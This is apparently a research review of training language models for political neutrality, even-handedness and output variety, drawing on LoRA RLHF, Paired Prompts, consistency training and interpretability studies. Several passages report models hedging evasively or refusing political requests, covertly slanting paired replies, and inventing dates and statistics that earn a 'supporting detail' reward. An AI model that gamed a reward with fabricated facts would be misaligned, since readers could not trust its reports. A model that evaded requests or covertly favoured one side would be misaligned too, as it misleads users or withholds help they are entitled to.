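The training method comes from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) and uses LoRA for both the reward model and the policy.

Hoffmann and colleagues applied it in three steps:

1. They trained a reward model on all 300 answers, adjusting about 4 million weights. It learned to score one answer at a time instead of comparing two.
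2. They used SFT to train a separate LoRA adapter for the policy on the 132 answers that scored at least 4.
3. They continued training that adapter with reinforcement learning for 2,000 steps, using the reward model's scores.

The biased answers were useful in the first step because a reward model has to learn which answers to give low scores. They are unsuitable for SFT, which would teach the policy to imitate them.

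Without the second step, reinforcement learning produced neutral answers to only 50.67% of questions on new topics. Sampling ten answers from the untrained model and keeping the one that the same reward model scored highest did better, at 62.33%.

That second figure is surprisingly low. The untrained model's answers were neutral 43% of the time, so if the ten answers were independent, at least one would be neutral in more than 99% of cases. Either the reward model often failed to pick a neutral answer, or the untrained model answered some questions in the same one-sided way almost every time. One published example fits the second explanation. When asked for arguments against online anonymity, PaLM 2 listed five and gave none in favour of it, even though it was instructed to be neutral.

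If the policy almost never writes a two-sided answer to such a question, reinforcement learning has almost no two-sided answers to reinforce. SFT on 132 good answers makes two-sided answers common, and reinforcement learning can then make the best ones more likely.

### Results on old and new topics

For the evaluation, the researchers put the 89 training topics and 30 new ones into ten question templates, such as "Tell me more about [topic]" and "I support [topic], what about you?" This gave 890 questions on the training topics and 300 on the new ones. The AI model Gemini 1.5 labeled each answer as neutral or not.

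Neutral answers range from adequate to excellent, so other AI raters also checked for supporting detail (facts, statistics, examples or historical context) and oversimplification (reducing an issue to generalities or a crude choice between two positions). Among the human-written neutral answers, those with higher scores had supporting detail more often and oversimplified less often.

The table gives the percentage of answers with each feature, first for training topics and then for new ones. In every row, the model also received a written instruction to answer neutrally.

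| Training | Neutral | Supporting detail | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA SFT, then LoRA reinforcement learning | 98.99 / 99.33 | 84.94 / 86.0 | 8.31 / 9.33 |
| LoRA SFT | 96.85 / 97.67 | 58.31 / 66.0 | 31.24 / 31.33 |
| Full SFT, then full RLHF | 96.83 / 95.03 | 84.05 / 62.91 | 37.75 / 38.23 |
| Full SFT | 94.94 / 92.33 | 80.0 / 53.67 | 42.25 / 53.33 |
| None, best of ten answers | 87.08 / 86.33 | 69.78 / 69.33 | 15.84 / 15.33 |
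| LoRA reinforcement learning without SFT | 83.6 / 84.33 | 44.38 / 49.33 | 27.3 / 19.0 |
| None | 80.56 / 79.67 | 36.85 / 30.67 | 58.2 / 57.0 |

Here "full" means that training could adjust all of the model's weights.

Reinforcement learning added little to neutrality, because LoRA SFT had already brought it close to 100%. On new topics, the SFT model failed on 7 of 300 questions and the final model on 2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Over all 1,190 questions, failures fell from 35 to 11, a clearer improvement.

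The larger effect was on the quality of the neutral answers. On new topics, reinforcement learning raised the share with supporting detail by 20 percentage points and cut the share that oversimplified by 22. Longer answers don't seem to explain this, since in five randomly chosen examples on new topics, the final model's answers were about as long overall as the SFT model's. Four of the five SFT answers contained a sentence beginning "Ultimately", compared with two of the final model's.

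### Why the fully trained models lost detail

The full RLHF model matched the best LoRA model on supporting detail for training topics, but its score fell from 84.05% to 62.91% on new topics. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that training all the weights overfits when data are scarce, while LoRA generalises.

The loss seems to have come from SFT rather than from reinforcement learning. Full SFT alone dropped even more, from 80.0% to 53.67%, and the reinforcement learning that followed raised the result on new topics by about nine points. The team didn't try full reinforcement learning on top of LoRA SFT, so it's unclear whether full reinforcement learning would overfit by itself.

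Full SFT ran for 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step. There were only 132 examples, so the model saw each one about 480 times and had plenty of opportunity to memorise facts about the drinking age or school uniforms. Those facts would count as supporting detail in answers on the same topics, but wouldn't help with questions about gerrymandering.

LoRA gives the model less room to memorise than full training does. Full training can change all 25 million numbers in a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix. The adapters here had rank 4, so the change to a matrix of that size must be the product of two thin matrices with 40,000 numbers in total. But limited room can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT adapter had about 6 million weights, probably enough to store 132 short answers, and was trained on each one about 390 times.

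LoRA may also help by keeping the model closer to where it started. In a reinforcement learning experiment from *What Broke & Why* (2026), full training changed the weights about seven times as much as LoRA did. It also changed the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, which LoRA did not. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA also changes a model's word choices less during instruction training, while full training fits the examples more closely. A model that stays close to its starting point can present information about gerrymandering from its earlier training in the new format.

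Such a tight limit generally doesn't hold back reinforcement learning. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning even at the lowest ranks, possibly because rewards carry so little information that few weights are needed to learn it. Sidahmed and colleagues also found the two methods roughly equal on tasks with larger datasets. In summarising Reddit posts, the LoRA policy beat a baseline in 86.5% of comparisons, and the fully trained policy beat it in 87%. LoRA's advantage on neutrality may therefore be specific to very small datasets.

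The learning rate may also have put full training at a disadvantage. Both kinds of SFT used a rate of 0.0001, the lowest the team tried for full training, and a lower rate might have reduced the overfitting. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full training with LoRA on classifying unsafe prompts and found that the best rate for full training was 0.000005, a tenth of the best rate for LoRA. At learning rates chosen in advance, full training was about two points more accurate than LoRA on the kind of data used in training. The models and tasks were different, so this doesn't identify the right rate for PaLM 2, but it does show why the two methods need separate tuning.

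### How much the written instruction does

The instruction added to each question is to answer from a neutral point of view, and it includes a sentence from Wikipedia's definition of that term. Adding it takes no effort, so it is the baseline for judging the training.

On new topics, the untrained model was neutral 43.0% of the time without the instruction and 79.67% with it. The trained model reached 94.0% without it and 99.33% with it. The instruction alone provides about 65% of the combined gain, and training alone provides about 90%. These gains overlap, so the instruction adds only about five percentage points after training.

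With the instruction, the untrained model gave balanced but thin answers on new topics. The share with supporting detail fell from 54.67% to 30.67%, and oversimplification rose from 27% to 57%. After training, the same instruction increased the share with supporting detail from 72.67% to 86%. The strongest case for the training is therefore that it makes neutral answers informative, and that most of the neutrality remains without the instruction.

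The instruction may also have improved the scores by telling the model what the rater would look for. The rater's prompt contains the same sentence from Wikipedia, almost word for word.

### An AI rater of neutrality

The rater agreed with the human verdict on 95% of the 300 human-written answers, but that may not be accurate enough for close cases. If all 15 errors were among the 80 answers that scored between 1 and 4, the rater was right on only 81% of those. Its 5% error rate is also larger than the difference in neutrality between the two best models.

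Small differences in wording are much harder to judge. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed language models sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as biased, along with the editors' corrected versions. GPT-4, the best of three older models, identified which were biased at most 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The models often relied on simple cues such as strongly subjective adjectives. A rater like that could miss the bias in an answer that gives both sides but subtly favours one.

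Human readers might not catch it either. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked paid workers to compare GPT-4's corrections with those of Wikipedia editors. The workers judged GPT-4's to be more neutral more often than the editors', although GPT-4 had made many changes that the editors had not. So the public and people experienced in applying the policy can mean different things by "neutral".

### How far the neutrality carried over

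The trained model passed two of the six tests of transfer set out earlier. It answered new questions on familiar topics and did equally well on new topics. The untrained model had similar neutrality scores on both sets of topics, so the new ones weren't simply easier.

But some of the new topics resembled the training topics. The training set included feminism, genetically modified food and alternative energy, while the new topics included women's rights, genetic engineering and nuclear energy. All the topics were controversies chosen from an American perspective, and the questions came from the same ten templates. The test therefore provides little evidence about disputes in other countries, or about questions whose assumptions are less obvious than those in "Everyone should back up [topic], right?"

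Gemini 1.5, which judged the trained model, was partly independent of the training. It had no part in training, and the reward came from human scores. However, the researchers checked Gemini on the same 300 answers that they had used to train the reward model, so any bias shared by the writers and raters of those answers would affect both the training and the check on Gemini. No independent group of people rated the trained model's answers.

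Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test other kinds of writing, such as news summaries, speeches or long conversations with a user who keeps pressing for agreement. Three of the ten templates ask for arguments on one side only, but in the published examples the trained model gives both sides. The rater counts this as neutral, but a student preparing for a debate might count it as a failure to answer. Researchers use paired political prompts to test separately whether a model helps both sides equally well.

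A model that has learned to follow "supporters argue" with "critics argue" might also do so where it is unwelcome, such as when someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. The training data and the evaluation both excluded questions with a scientific consensus, so the evaluation could not have detected this.

Hoffmann and colleagues also did not measure how the training affects accuracy. The rater for supporting detail checks whether an answer contains facts, not whether they are true, and they acknowledge that the trained model sometimes invents facts. One of its published answers gives 2022 as the year the US tax authority classified cryptocurrency as property, but the correct year is 2014. The SFT model's answer to the same question has fewer specifics and does not contain this mistake. Some of the 20-point gain in supporting detail may therefore come from false details.

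### Rewarding coverage directly

A later project tested transfer more widely. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train small models to present the range of views that people hold on a situation. Their main reward compares the answer with a list of viewpoints that a model wrote and people reviewed, instead of predicting an overall human score. An answer that matches four of the eight viewpoints on a list has a coverage of 0.5. A second reward discourages repeating one viewpoint in different words, and a third rewards the required format.

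Training raised the average coverage score of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 16.6 to 46.7 on test questions. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised the score only to 27.2, about a third of that gain, whereas an instruction provided about two-thirds of the gain in neutrality for PaLM 2. Fu and colleagues report that the improvement also held on a separately built benchmark and with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

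Their reward departs even further from Wikipedia's idea of proportion. It gives equal credit for each viewpoint on the list, whether most people hold it or very few do, so a policy gets no extra reward for indicating which views are common.

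## Even-handed treatment of opposing political requests

A model that answers one political question neutrally may still treat opposing requests differently. For example, it might write a vivid essay in favour of gun control and a dull one against it, which a reader would notice only by comparing the two. Developers therefore now test models on pairs of opposing requests, and a team at the Center for AI Safety has used reinforcement learning to make a model treat the two sides more alike.

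### Rewarding Claude for written traits

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains its Claude models to be even-handed. It uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that come closer to a set of written traits, a process it calls character training. One trait is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another is to "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Anthropic has used traits like these since early 2024. The post doesn't specify who or what judges the replies, or which reinforcement learning algorithm is used.

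One trait rules out rhetoric that could unduly change people's political views, but under Anthropic's list of ideal behaviours, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. These goals conflict when a user asks for a persuasive essay about abortion, and a model could resolve the conflict differently depending on which side the essay supports.

Before every conversation on Claude.ai, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in which Anthropic tells it to follow the same ideal behaviours.

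### The Paired Prompts test

To measure the result, Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. In one pair, for example, the two prompts take the Democratic and Republican sides on healthcare. The tasks include persuasive essays, funny stories and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

- Even-handedness is whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
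- Opposing perspectives is how often a reply acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats.
- Refusals is how often the model declines the request.

Even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views in 46% of its replies and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4 Maverick. One of the tested models did the grading, but it gave two competitors higher scores than itself.

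When Anthropic tried other graders, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness on 92% of the pairs, and Opus 4.1 on 94%. Human graders had agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them.

The graders also applied different standards of even-handedness. In the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply only said the issue was complex instead of doing what the user asked, or in which one side's case was clearly more persuasive. Claude graded both kinds of pair as failures. The gap between the graders was largest for Llama 4.

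Anthropic acknowledges that the test mostly covers US politics, scores single replies rather than conversations and gives every topic equal weight. A bigger limitation for this report is that the results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both Claude models ran with the system prompt, and Anthropic published no scores for a version without character training, so the 95% reflects pretraining, all of post-training and the system prompt together.

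### Scores from 2026

Claude's scores barely changed over the following months. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

In September, Anthropic published results measured without the system prompt. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in the score came from funny stories that argue a political position and from requests to persuade the user. Because the model reached this score without the system prompt, most of its even-handedness must come from training. Character training is only one part of that training, and the card does not separate its effect from the rest.

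Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an editorial on an automated news site, Anthropic reported 99% even-handedness for three Claude 5.5 models in October. The site ran its own 36 pairs on two of them, and a judge from another company passed between 34 and 36. That is too few pairs to check a figure of 99%, since a model that failed 8% of the time would still pass all 36 about one time in twenty.

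### Covert bias and two ways to hide it

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety set a stricter test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They define covert political bias as a model's unequal treatment of matching left-wing and right-wing topics when it takes no open position. In their main example, GPT-5.5 answered the same hostile question about Christianity and Islam with replies that might each be defensible alone. It criticised Christianity as a whole, under ten headings, but refused to make "a blanket attack" on Islam and instead blamed particular governments, extremist movements and interpretations.

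The team listed 38 techniques that can produce such a slant. For example, a writer can report that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it, demand more evidence from one side, or bury an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph.

Their test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or labour unions and the Chamber of Commerce. Combining each pair with five sentence templates and four words ("good", "bad", "right" and "wrong") gives 1,000 pairs of prompts. For example, a request for evidence that Obama is bad might be paired with a request for evidence that Reagan is bad.

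For Sentiment Consistency, a judge reads both replies together and rates the difference in rhetoric and framing as none, slight or frequent. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge rates each reply separately on how directly and substantively it does what the user asked. Despite its name, this measure averages helpfulness and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that scored 100% on left-wing topics and 50% on right-wing ones would get 75%, as would a model that scored 75% on both.

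A model can score well on either measure alone without treating people fairly. If it hedges and evades on every topic, its replies will be similar in tone but useless. Claude 3 Opus (2024) came close to this. Of the commercial models in the study, it had the highest Sentiment Consistency (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%).

Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness shifted a newer model's scores in the same direction. When Phan and colleagues added them to Claude Opus 4.7, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

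The opposite shortcut is to go along with whatever the prompt asks. Phan and colleagues expect a model that does this to score well on helpfulness and badly on sentiment, because each reply is manipulative in the direction the user requested. A model that argued equally zealously for both sides could avoid the low sentiment score. When asked to argue a position, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment. Its sentiment score dropped to 18.0% when it was asked to tell the user how good or bad something is.

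### Multiplying balance by usefulness

The team's method, Political Consistency Training, rewards both qualities in one training run. The topics come from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge.

Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts ask how good or bad something is. The judge scores replies to these prompts for helpfulness. The reward ranges from −4 for gibberish to 2 for a reply that makes the requested case with specific evidence and shows awareness of strong objections. Presenting both sides equally counts as a failure to answer. Hoffmann and colleagues' neutral PaLM 2, which gave both sides even when asked for one, would have scored poorly under this reward.

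The other half simply ask the model to describe a topic, such as Nancy Pelosi. For each of these topics, Gemini wrote two reference answers in advance, called anchors. Both appear neutral, but one has a hidden left-wing slant and the other a hidden right-wing slant. The judge places the new reply on a scale between them and separately scores how useful it is. The reward is

r = B × U

The balance score, B, is 4 if the reply falls midway between the anchors, 2 if it is somewhat slanted, and 1 if it is as slanted as an anchor. The usefulness score, U, is 0 if the reply is broken or only lists facts, 1 if it has substance but no real conclusion, and 3 if it weighs the evidence and reaches a judgement.

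Suppose the model writes five descriptions of a senator. The table shows the reward each would get, and the reward it would get if the two numbers were added instead.

| Reply | B | U | B × U | B + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly balanced, but only lists offices and dates | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Balanced, but concludes only that the senator "remains a significant figure" | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted, with a detailed assessment | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
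| Somewhat slanted, with a detailed assessment | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Balanced, with a detailed assessment | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |

The perfectly balanced list scores zero because the scores are multiplied. If they were added, it would score 4 points, more than half of the maximum, and the model could get those points without making any judgement.

This reward gives a somewhat slanted assessment 6 points and a balanced but evasive reply 4. Phan and colleagues used GRPO, so if a group contained only these two kinds of reply, training would make the slanted ones more likely. They accept this to prevent fence-sitting. The reward also reflects a different ideal from Anthropic's, since several of Claude's traits discourage it from giving verdicts on politics at all.

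### What the training changed

The team trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using LoRA. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the rewards and GPT-5.5 scored the test.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
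| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The small model overtook every commercial model in the comparison on both measures. Its helpfulness must also be fairly equal between the sides, because with an overall score of 95.1%, even 100% on one side would mean about 90% on the other. Its rhetoric is still far from symmetrical, at 61.5%. If that percentage is a simple rescaling of the judge's scores from 0 to 2, it corresponds to an average of about 0.8, close to "slight" bias.

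The improvement doesn't depend on one judge. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the trained model's Sentiment Consistency at 59.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 45.2%, each at least 24 points above the same judge's score for the untrained model. Gemini, which had supplied the rewards, gave lower scores than GPT-5.5, so there is no sign that Qwen learned tricks that work only on Gemini. But all four judges used the same list of techniques, and strong models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. No human readers compared the replies.

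Training scored each reply by itself, either for helpfulness or for its position between two anchors, and never rewarded the model for matching one reply to another. The symmetry between paired replies is therefore a form of transfer. However, the template "Tell me how good X is" appears in both training and testing, and the team doesn't describe removing the test's topics from the training set. The gain also held on other wordings. Sentiment Consistency rose by 40 points on the shared template, by 40 on requests to argue a position and by 34 on requests for evidence.

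The helpfulness judge is instructed to look for dates, statistics and court cases, but not to check them. A 14-billion-parameter model could therefore earn the reward by inventing such details for both sides equally. PaLM 2 similarly became more specific but was sometimes wrong.

### Three tests outside the training task

Phan and colleagues then looked for changes in behaviour that they had not rewarded.

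The first test estimates how the model values different people's lives. The model makes a long series of choices between outcomes for different groups. The researchers use these choices to calculate an exchange rate, which is how many members of one group count as much as a given number from a reference group. A rate of 1 means equal value. They report the average distance of log₁₀(rate) from zero, and the table shows this as a typical ratio.

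| Category | Reference | Distance before | Distance after | Typical ratio before | Typical ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | White people | 1.58 | 0.52 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Political orientation | Moderates | 1.45 | 0.68 | 28 | 4.8 |
| Religion | Atheists | 0.42 | 0.29 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Public figures | The model itself | 1.55 | 1.18 | 35 | 15 |

Before training, Qwen's outputs placed a lower value on every non-white group than on white people. After training, the values for all four groups were much closer to equal, but the typical ratio was still large, at 3.3.

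On Anthropic's Paired Prompts, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and refusals fell from 4% to none. The share of replies that mentioned opposing views rose from 39% to 43%, so the model did not become more even-handed by dropping caveats. This test is the closest of the three to the training because it also checks whether the model helps both sides, though its prompts are worded differently. Scores from different teams are not directly comparable, as Phan and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.7 at 90% on this test, while Anthropic reported 95%.

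In the last test, the model chooses which of two US policies it would prefer, from a set of 136 proposals. Its answers place it on an axis built from the preferences of 38 politicians and party platforms, as simulated by a Llama model, with Joe Biden at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. Training moved Qwen from −8.1 to −5.0, a little over a third of the way to zero but still clearly on the Democratic side.

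### Fairness, or a habit of symmetry

These results show that the effect spread well beyond descriptions of senators, but it's harder to tell what the model learned. It may have acquired a general disposition to be fair, or it may have learned to treat any two things alike when a prompt sets one against the other. All three tests count greater equality or a more central position as an improvement, so both explanations predict the same scores.

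A third possibility is that the model's preferences just became weaker. That might bring it closer to the centre on policy, but it wouldn't explain the exchange rates. If Qwen's choices depended less on which group people belonged to and also less on how many there were, the two effects would cancel and the ratio would stay the same. Its choices must have become less sensitive to the group in particular.

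The result for public figures is some evidence against a blanket habit of equal treatment. The distance from equal value fell by only about a quarter, a smaller proportion than in any other category, because the model still gave a few highly polarising people low values. But equality may be the wrong target in this category. Each figure's value is measured relative to the model itself, so a perfect score would mean that Qwen valued itself the same as each of the 64 figures, which include Vladimir Putin, Malala Yousafzai and six AI agents.

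To tell whether a model is being fair or just treating both sides alike out of habit, researchers would need to test it on pairs that a fair judge would treat differently, such as a well-supported claim and a false one. A model with the habit would start to treat the two claims more alike. Phan and colleagues report no such test.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Comparing two replies is practical because nobody has to decide which side is right. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher quoted in The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*, says that most political questions have no known true answer because answering them takes values as well as facts. If so, equal treatment is one of the few standards that both sides could accept.

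The two halves of a pair are not always equivalent. Phan and colleagues match Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and they match systemic racism with rugged individualism. An accurate account of one subject may contain damaging facts that have no counterpart in an account of the other. A judge looking only for asymmetry could penalise the model for reporting those facts.

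The team's list of manipulative techniques includes false balance, giving a fringe view the same weight as a consensus. They argue that the training does not change how the model treats consensus. The anchor prompts forbid incorrect claims, so the two anchors should agree on established facts and differ only in framing, and their midpoint should be accurate too.

That protects individual facts better than it protects their relative importance. Suppose a policy has one large, well-documented benefit and one small, doubtful cost. An answer slanted against the policy could truthfully dwell on the cost, and one slanted in its favour on the benefit. An answer halfway between them would give both about the same space, which would mislead the reader. Phan and colleagues concede a related point, that the midpoint on a policy issue is not necessarily the consensus position.

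Accuracy and balance may even conflict. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Fulay and others that training for truthfulness can itself make a model lean left, and they take it as a reason to correct for political bias separately. A critic could take it as a warning that the correction will make the model somewhat less truthful.

One response is to choose pairs of requests that clearly deserve the same treatment. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses scenarios that are legally equivalent but involve different countries, along with control pairs, so that ordinary variation between two replies doesn't count as political bias. Two larger Qwen models showed the biggest gaps between the political pairs and the controls. They rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of the political pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. Phan and colleagues' test has no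 such control, so it is unclear how close to 100% a perfectly fair model would score.

Another approach is to compare accuracy instead of tone. *Polistemics* (2026) tests whether models report the positions of German and Dutch parties equally faithfully, and with equally appropriate confidence. This works for more than two parties and doesn't require them to have equally good arguments. With good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. Without it, a Qwen model scored 28 percentage points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the others.

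Equal accuracy may also be closer to what users need. In a sample from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on how to vote. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stands, which usually has a correct answer.

A model that helps both sides equally may also still favour one side in its own answers. In June 2026 the Washington Post put more than two dozen political questions to several models. It asked for 30-word answers, and journalists classified the arguments as left-leaning, right-leaning or mixed, according to *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. Yet the two models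 scored almost the same on Paired Prompts in Phan and colleagues' tests, 90% and 91%.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 57% of the time. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second view, but Gemini usually included one. Paired Prompts, by contrast, mostly measures whether a model will argue whichever side the user asks for. A model can do that equally well for both sides and still favour one when the user doesn't specify a side.

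### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

Every test so far examines what a model writes. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the internals of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training.

Tam had earlier trained a simple classifier on the post-trained model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, and used it to identify a direction in that activity separating Republican from Democratic text. Given one tweet from each party, the classifier would rank them correctly about 93.5% of the time. Tam then gave both versions of the model the openings of 84 sentences and measured where each opening fell along this direction.

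The untrained model's scores covered a range of 1.75 and the post-trained model's only 0.40. Given "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the untrained model continued in the foundation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government, while the post-trained model described the foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

Tam next broke the internal activity into thousands of features and identified five that corresponded to recognisable political content, such as attacks on Biden. In the post-trained model, all five were inactive on every prompt. When Tam artificially added the anti-Biden feature, the untrained model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the post-trained model still described them neutrally.

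The post-trained model still had the partisan direction, however. In Tam's earlier work, steering it along the whole direction, rather than along one feature, made it reverse its stance and invent political authorities. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected partisan knowledge from the model's normal output without removing it.

The classifier partly detected style. The post-trained model's scores sat slightly on the Republican side, although its answers didn't lean right. The feature that contributed most to this offset responded to numbered lists, cited sources and formal language. Republicans had written 18 of the 20 tweets that activated it most strongly, so a neutral answer formatted as a list scored as slightly Republican. Caution is also needed with the untrained model's scores, because Tam derived the direction from the post-trained model.

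Llama 3.1 went through supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (which keeps the best of several sampled replies) and DPO, but no reinforcement learning. The study is therefore not evidence of how reinforcement learning affects partisan structure, and Tam notes that a model trained with PPO might behave differently. But DPO optimises the same objective as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, so a similar result is plausible for Claude or for Phan and colleagues' Qwen, though nobody has shown one.

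A model can write neutral answers while its internal partisan structure survives, so neutral answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning don't show that the structure has gone. Qwen's policy preferences shifted even when it had to choose between two policies, which suggests that it learned more than to hedge. But that test also measured only outputs. Running Tam's analysis on Qwen before and after the training would be more informative.

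A surviving partisan direction is not necessarily a fault, because a model has to know how Republicans and Democrats argue to represent either side well. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Tam worries that a model may infer a user's politics over a long conversation and begin to lean the same way. Paired Prompts and the test by Phan and colleagues both use single requests, so neither would detect this.

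## Varied answers: rewarding difference as well as quality

Variety, unlike humour or neutrality, can be seen only by comparing several replies to the same prompt, and models often lack it. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), Qwen3-8B was asked for a well-received book six times and answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* each time. Each reply is reasonable by itself, so a judge that scores replies one at a time would not detect the repetition.

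This loss of variety is called mode collapse. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers first observed it in generative adversarial networks, an older kind of model that often produced only a few of the kinds of example in its training data. In language models, it is a problem for anyone who wants ten different story ideas and for developers who train new models on generated text. Two recent methods, Darling and MoDA, counter it by rewarding replies for differing from one another as well as for being good.

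### Why maximising reward removes variety

Suppose a model has to name a shade of blue, and the judge gives 8 points to both "navy" and "cerulean". A policy that always answers "navy" averages 8 points, and so does one that alternates between the two. Reinforcement learning maximises the average, so it doesn't favour the varied policy. If "navy" gets 8.1 points, the best policy never answers "cerulean". In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse to this property of the objective.

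*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, people still wouldn't want a model that always wrote the single best text.

The KL penalty changes the best policy, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that it often fails to preserve variety. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp( r / β ), so when β is small, a slightly higher reward makes one reply far more probable than another.

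Equal rewards don't produce equal probabilities either. If the starting model is 20 times as likely to produce "navy" as "cerulean" and both earn 8 points, the ideal policy keeps that 20 to 1 ratio, whatever the value of β. The two would be equally likely only if the reward for "cerulean" were higher by β · log 20, or about 3β. GX-Chen and colleagues propose adding this kind of bonus to every good but rare reply, and report more variety with no loss of quality.

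### Early evidence from summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurements of how reinforcement learning affects the variety of a model's answers, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, and had each version write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post were much more alike after PPO than after SFT alone.

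Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if the model had acquired a house style. Using the same reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model did not have this effect, so the reward model's preferences can't fully explain it.

When Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, both quality and the variety of summaries for a given post fell, though the penalty should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The exact solution describes the best possible policy, which PPO may not reach, but the result remains unexplained.

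Reinforcement learning also generalised better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the loss of variety harder to avoid. In a separate comparison of models trained to follow instructions, the RLHF model did much better than the SFT model on requests with several steps, which were the least like the training data. Kirk and colleagues saw a trade-off between generalisation and variety, and suspected that better methods could reduce it.

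SFT can reduce variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect a model's range of likely next tokens and its range of complete outputs.

### Different words, same answer

Two replies can share hardly any words and still make the same suggestion. The common measures of variety differ in how well they detect this:

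- **Distinct n-grams** counts the different runs of n words in a set of replies. It measures wording only.
- **Embedding distance** compares the replies' sentence-encoder representations, averaging one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. It is 0 for identical replies and about 1 for unrelated ones.
- **The Vendi score** estimates how many different replies a set effectively contains. It takes a matrix of the similarities between replies, scales it so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and computes exp( −Σ λ log λ ). Ten replies that form two unrelated groups of five identical ones score 2. Nine identical replies and one unrelated one score only about 1.4.
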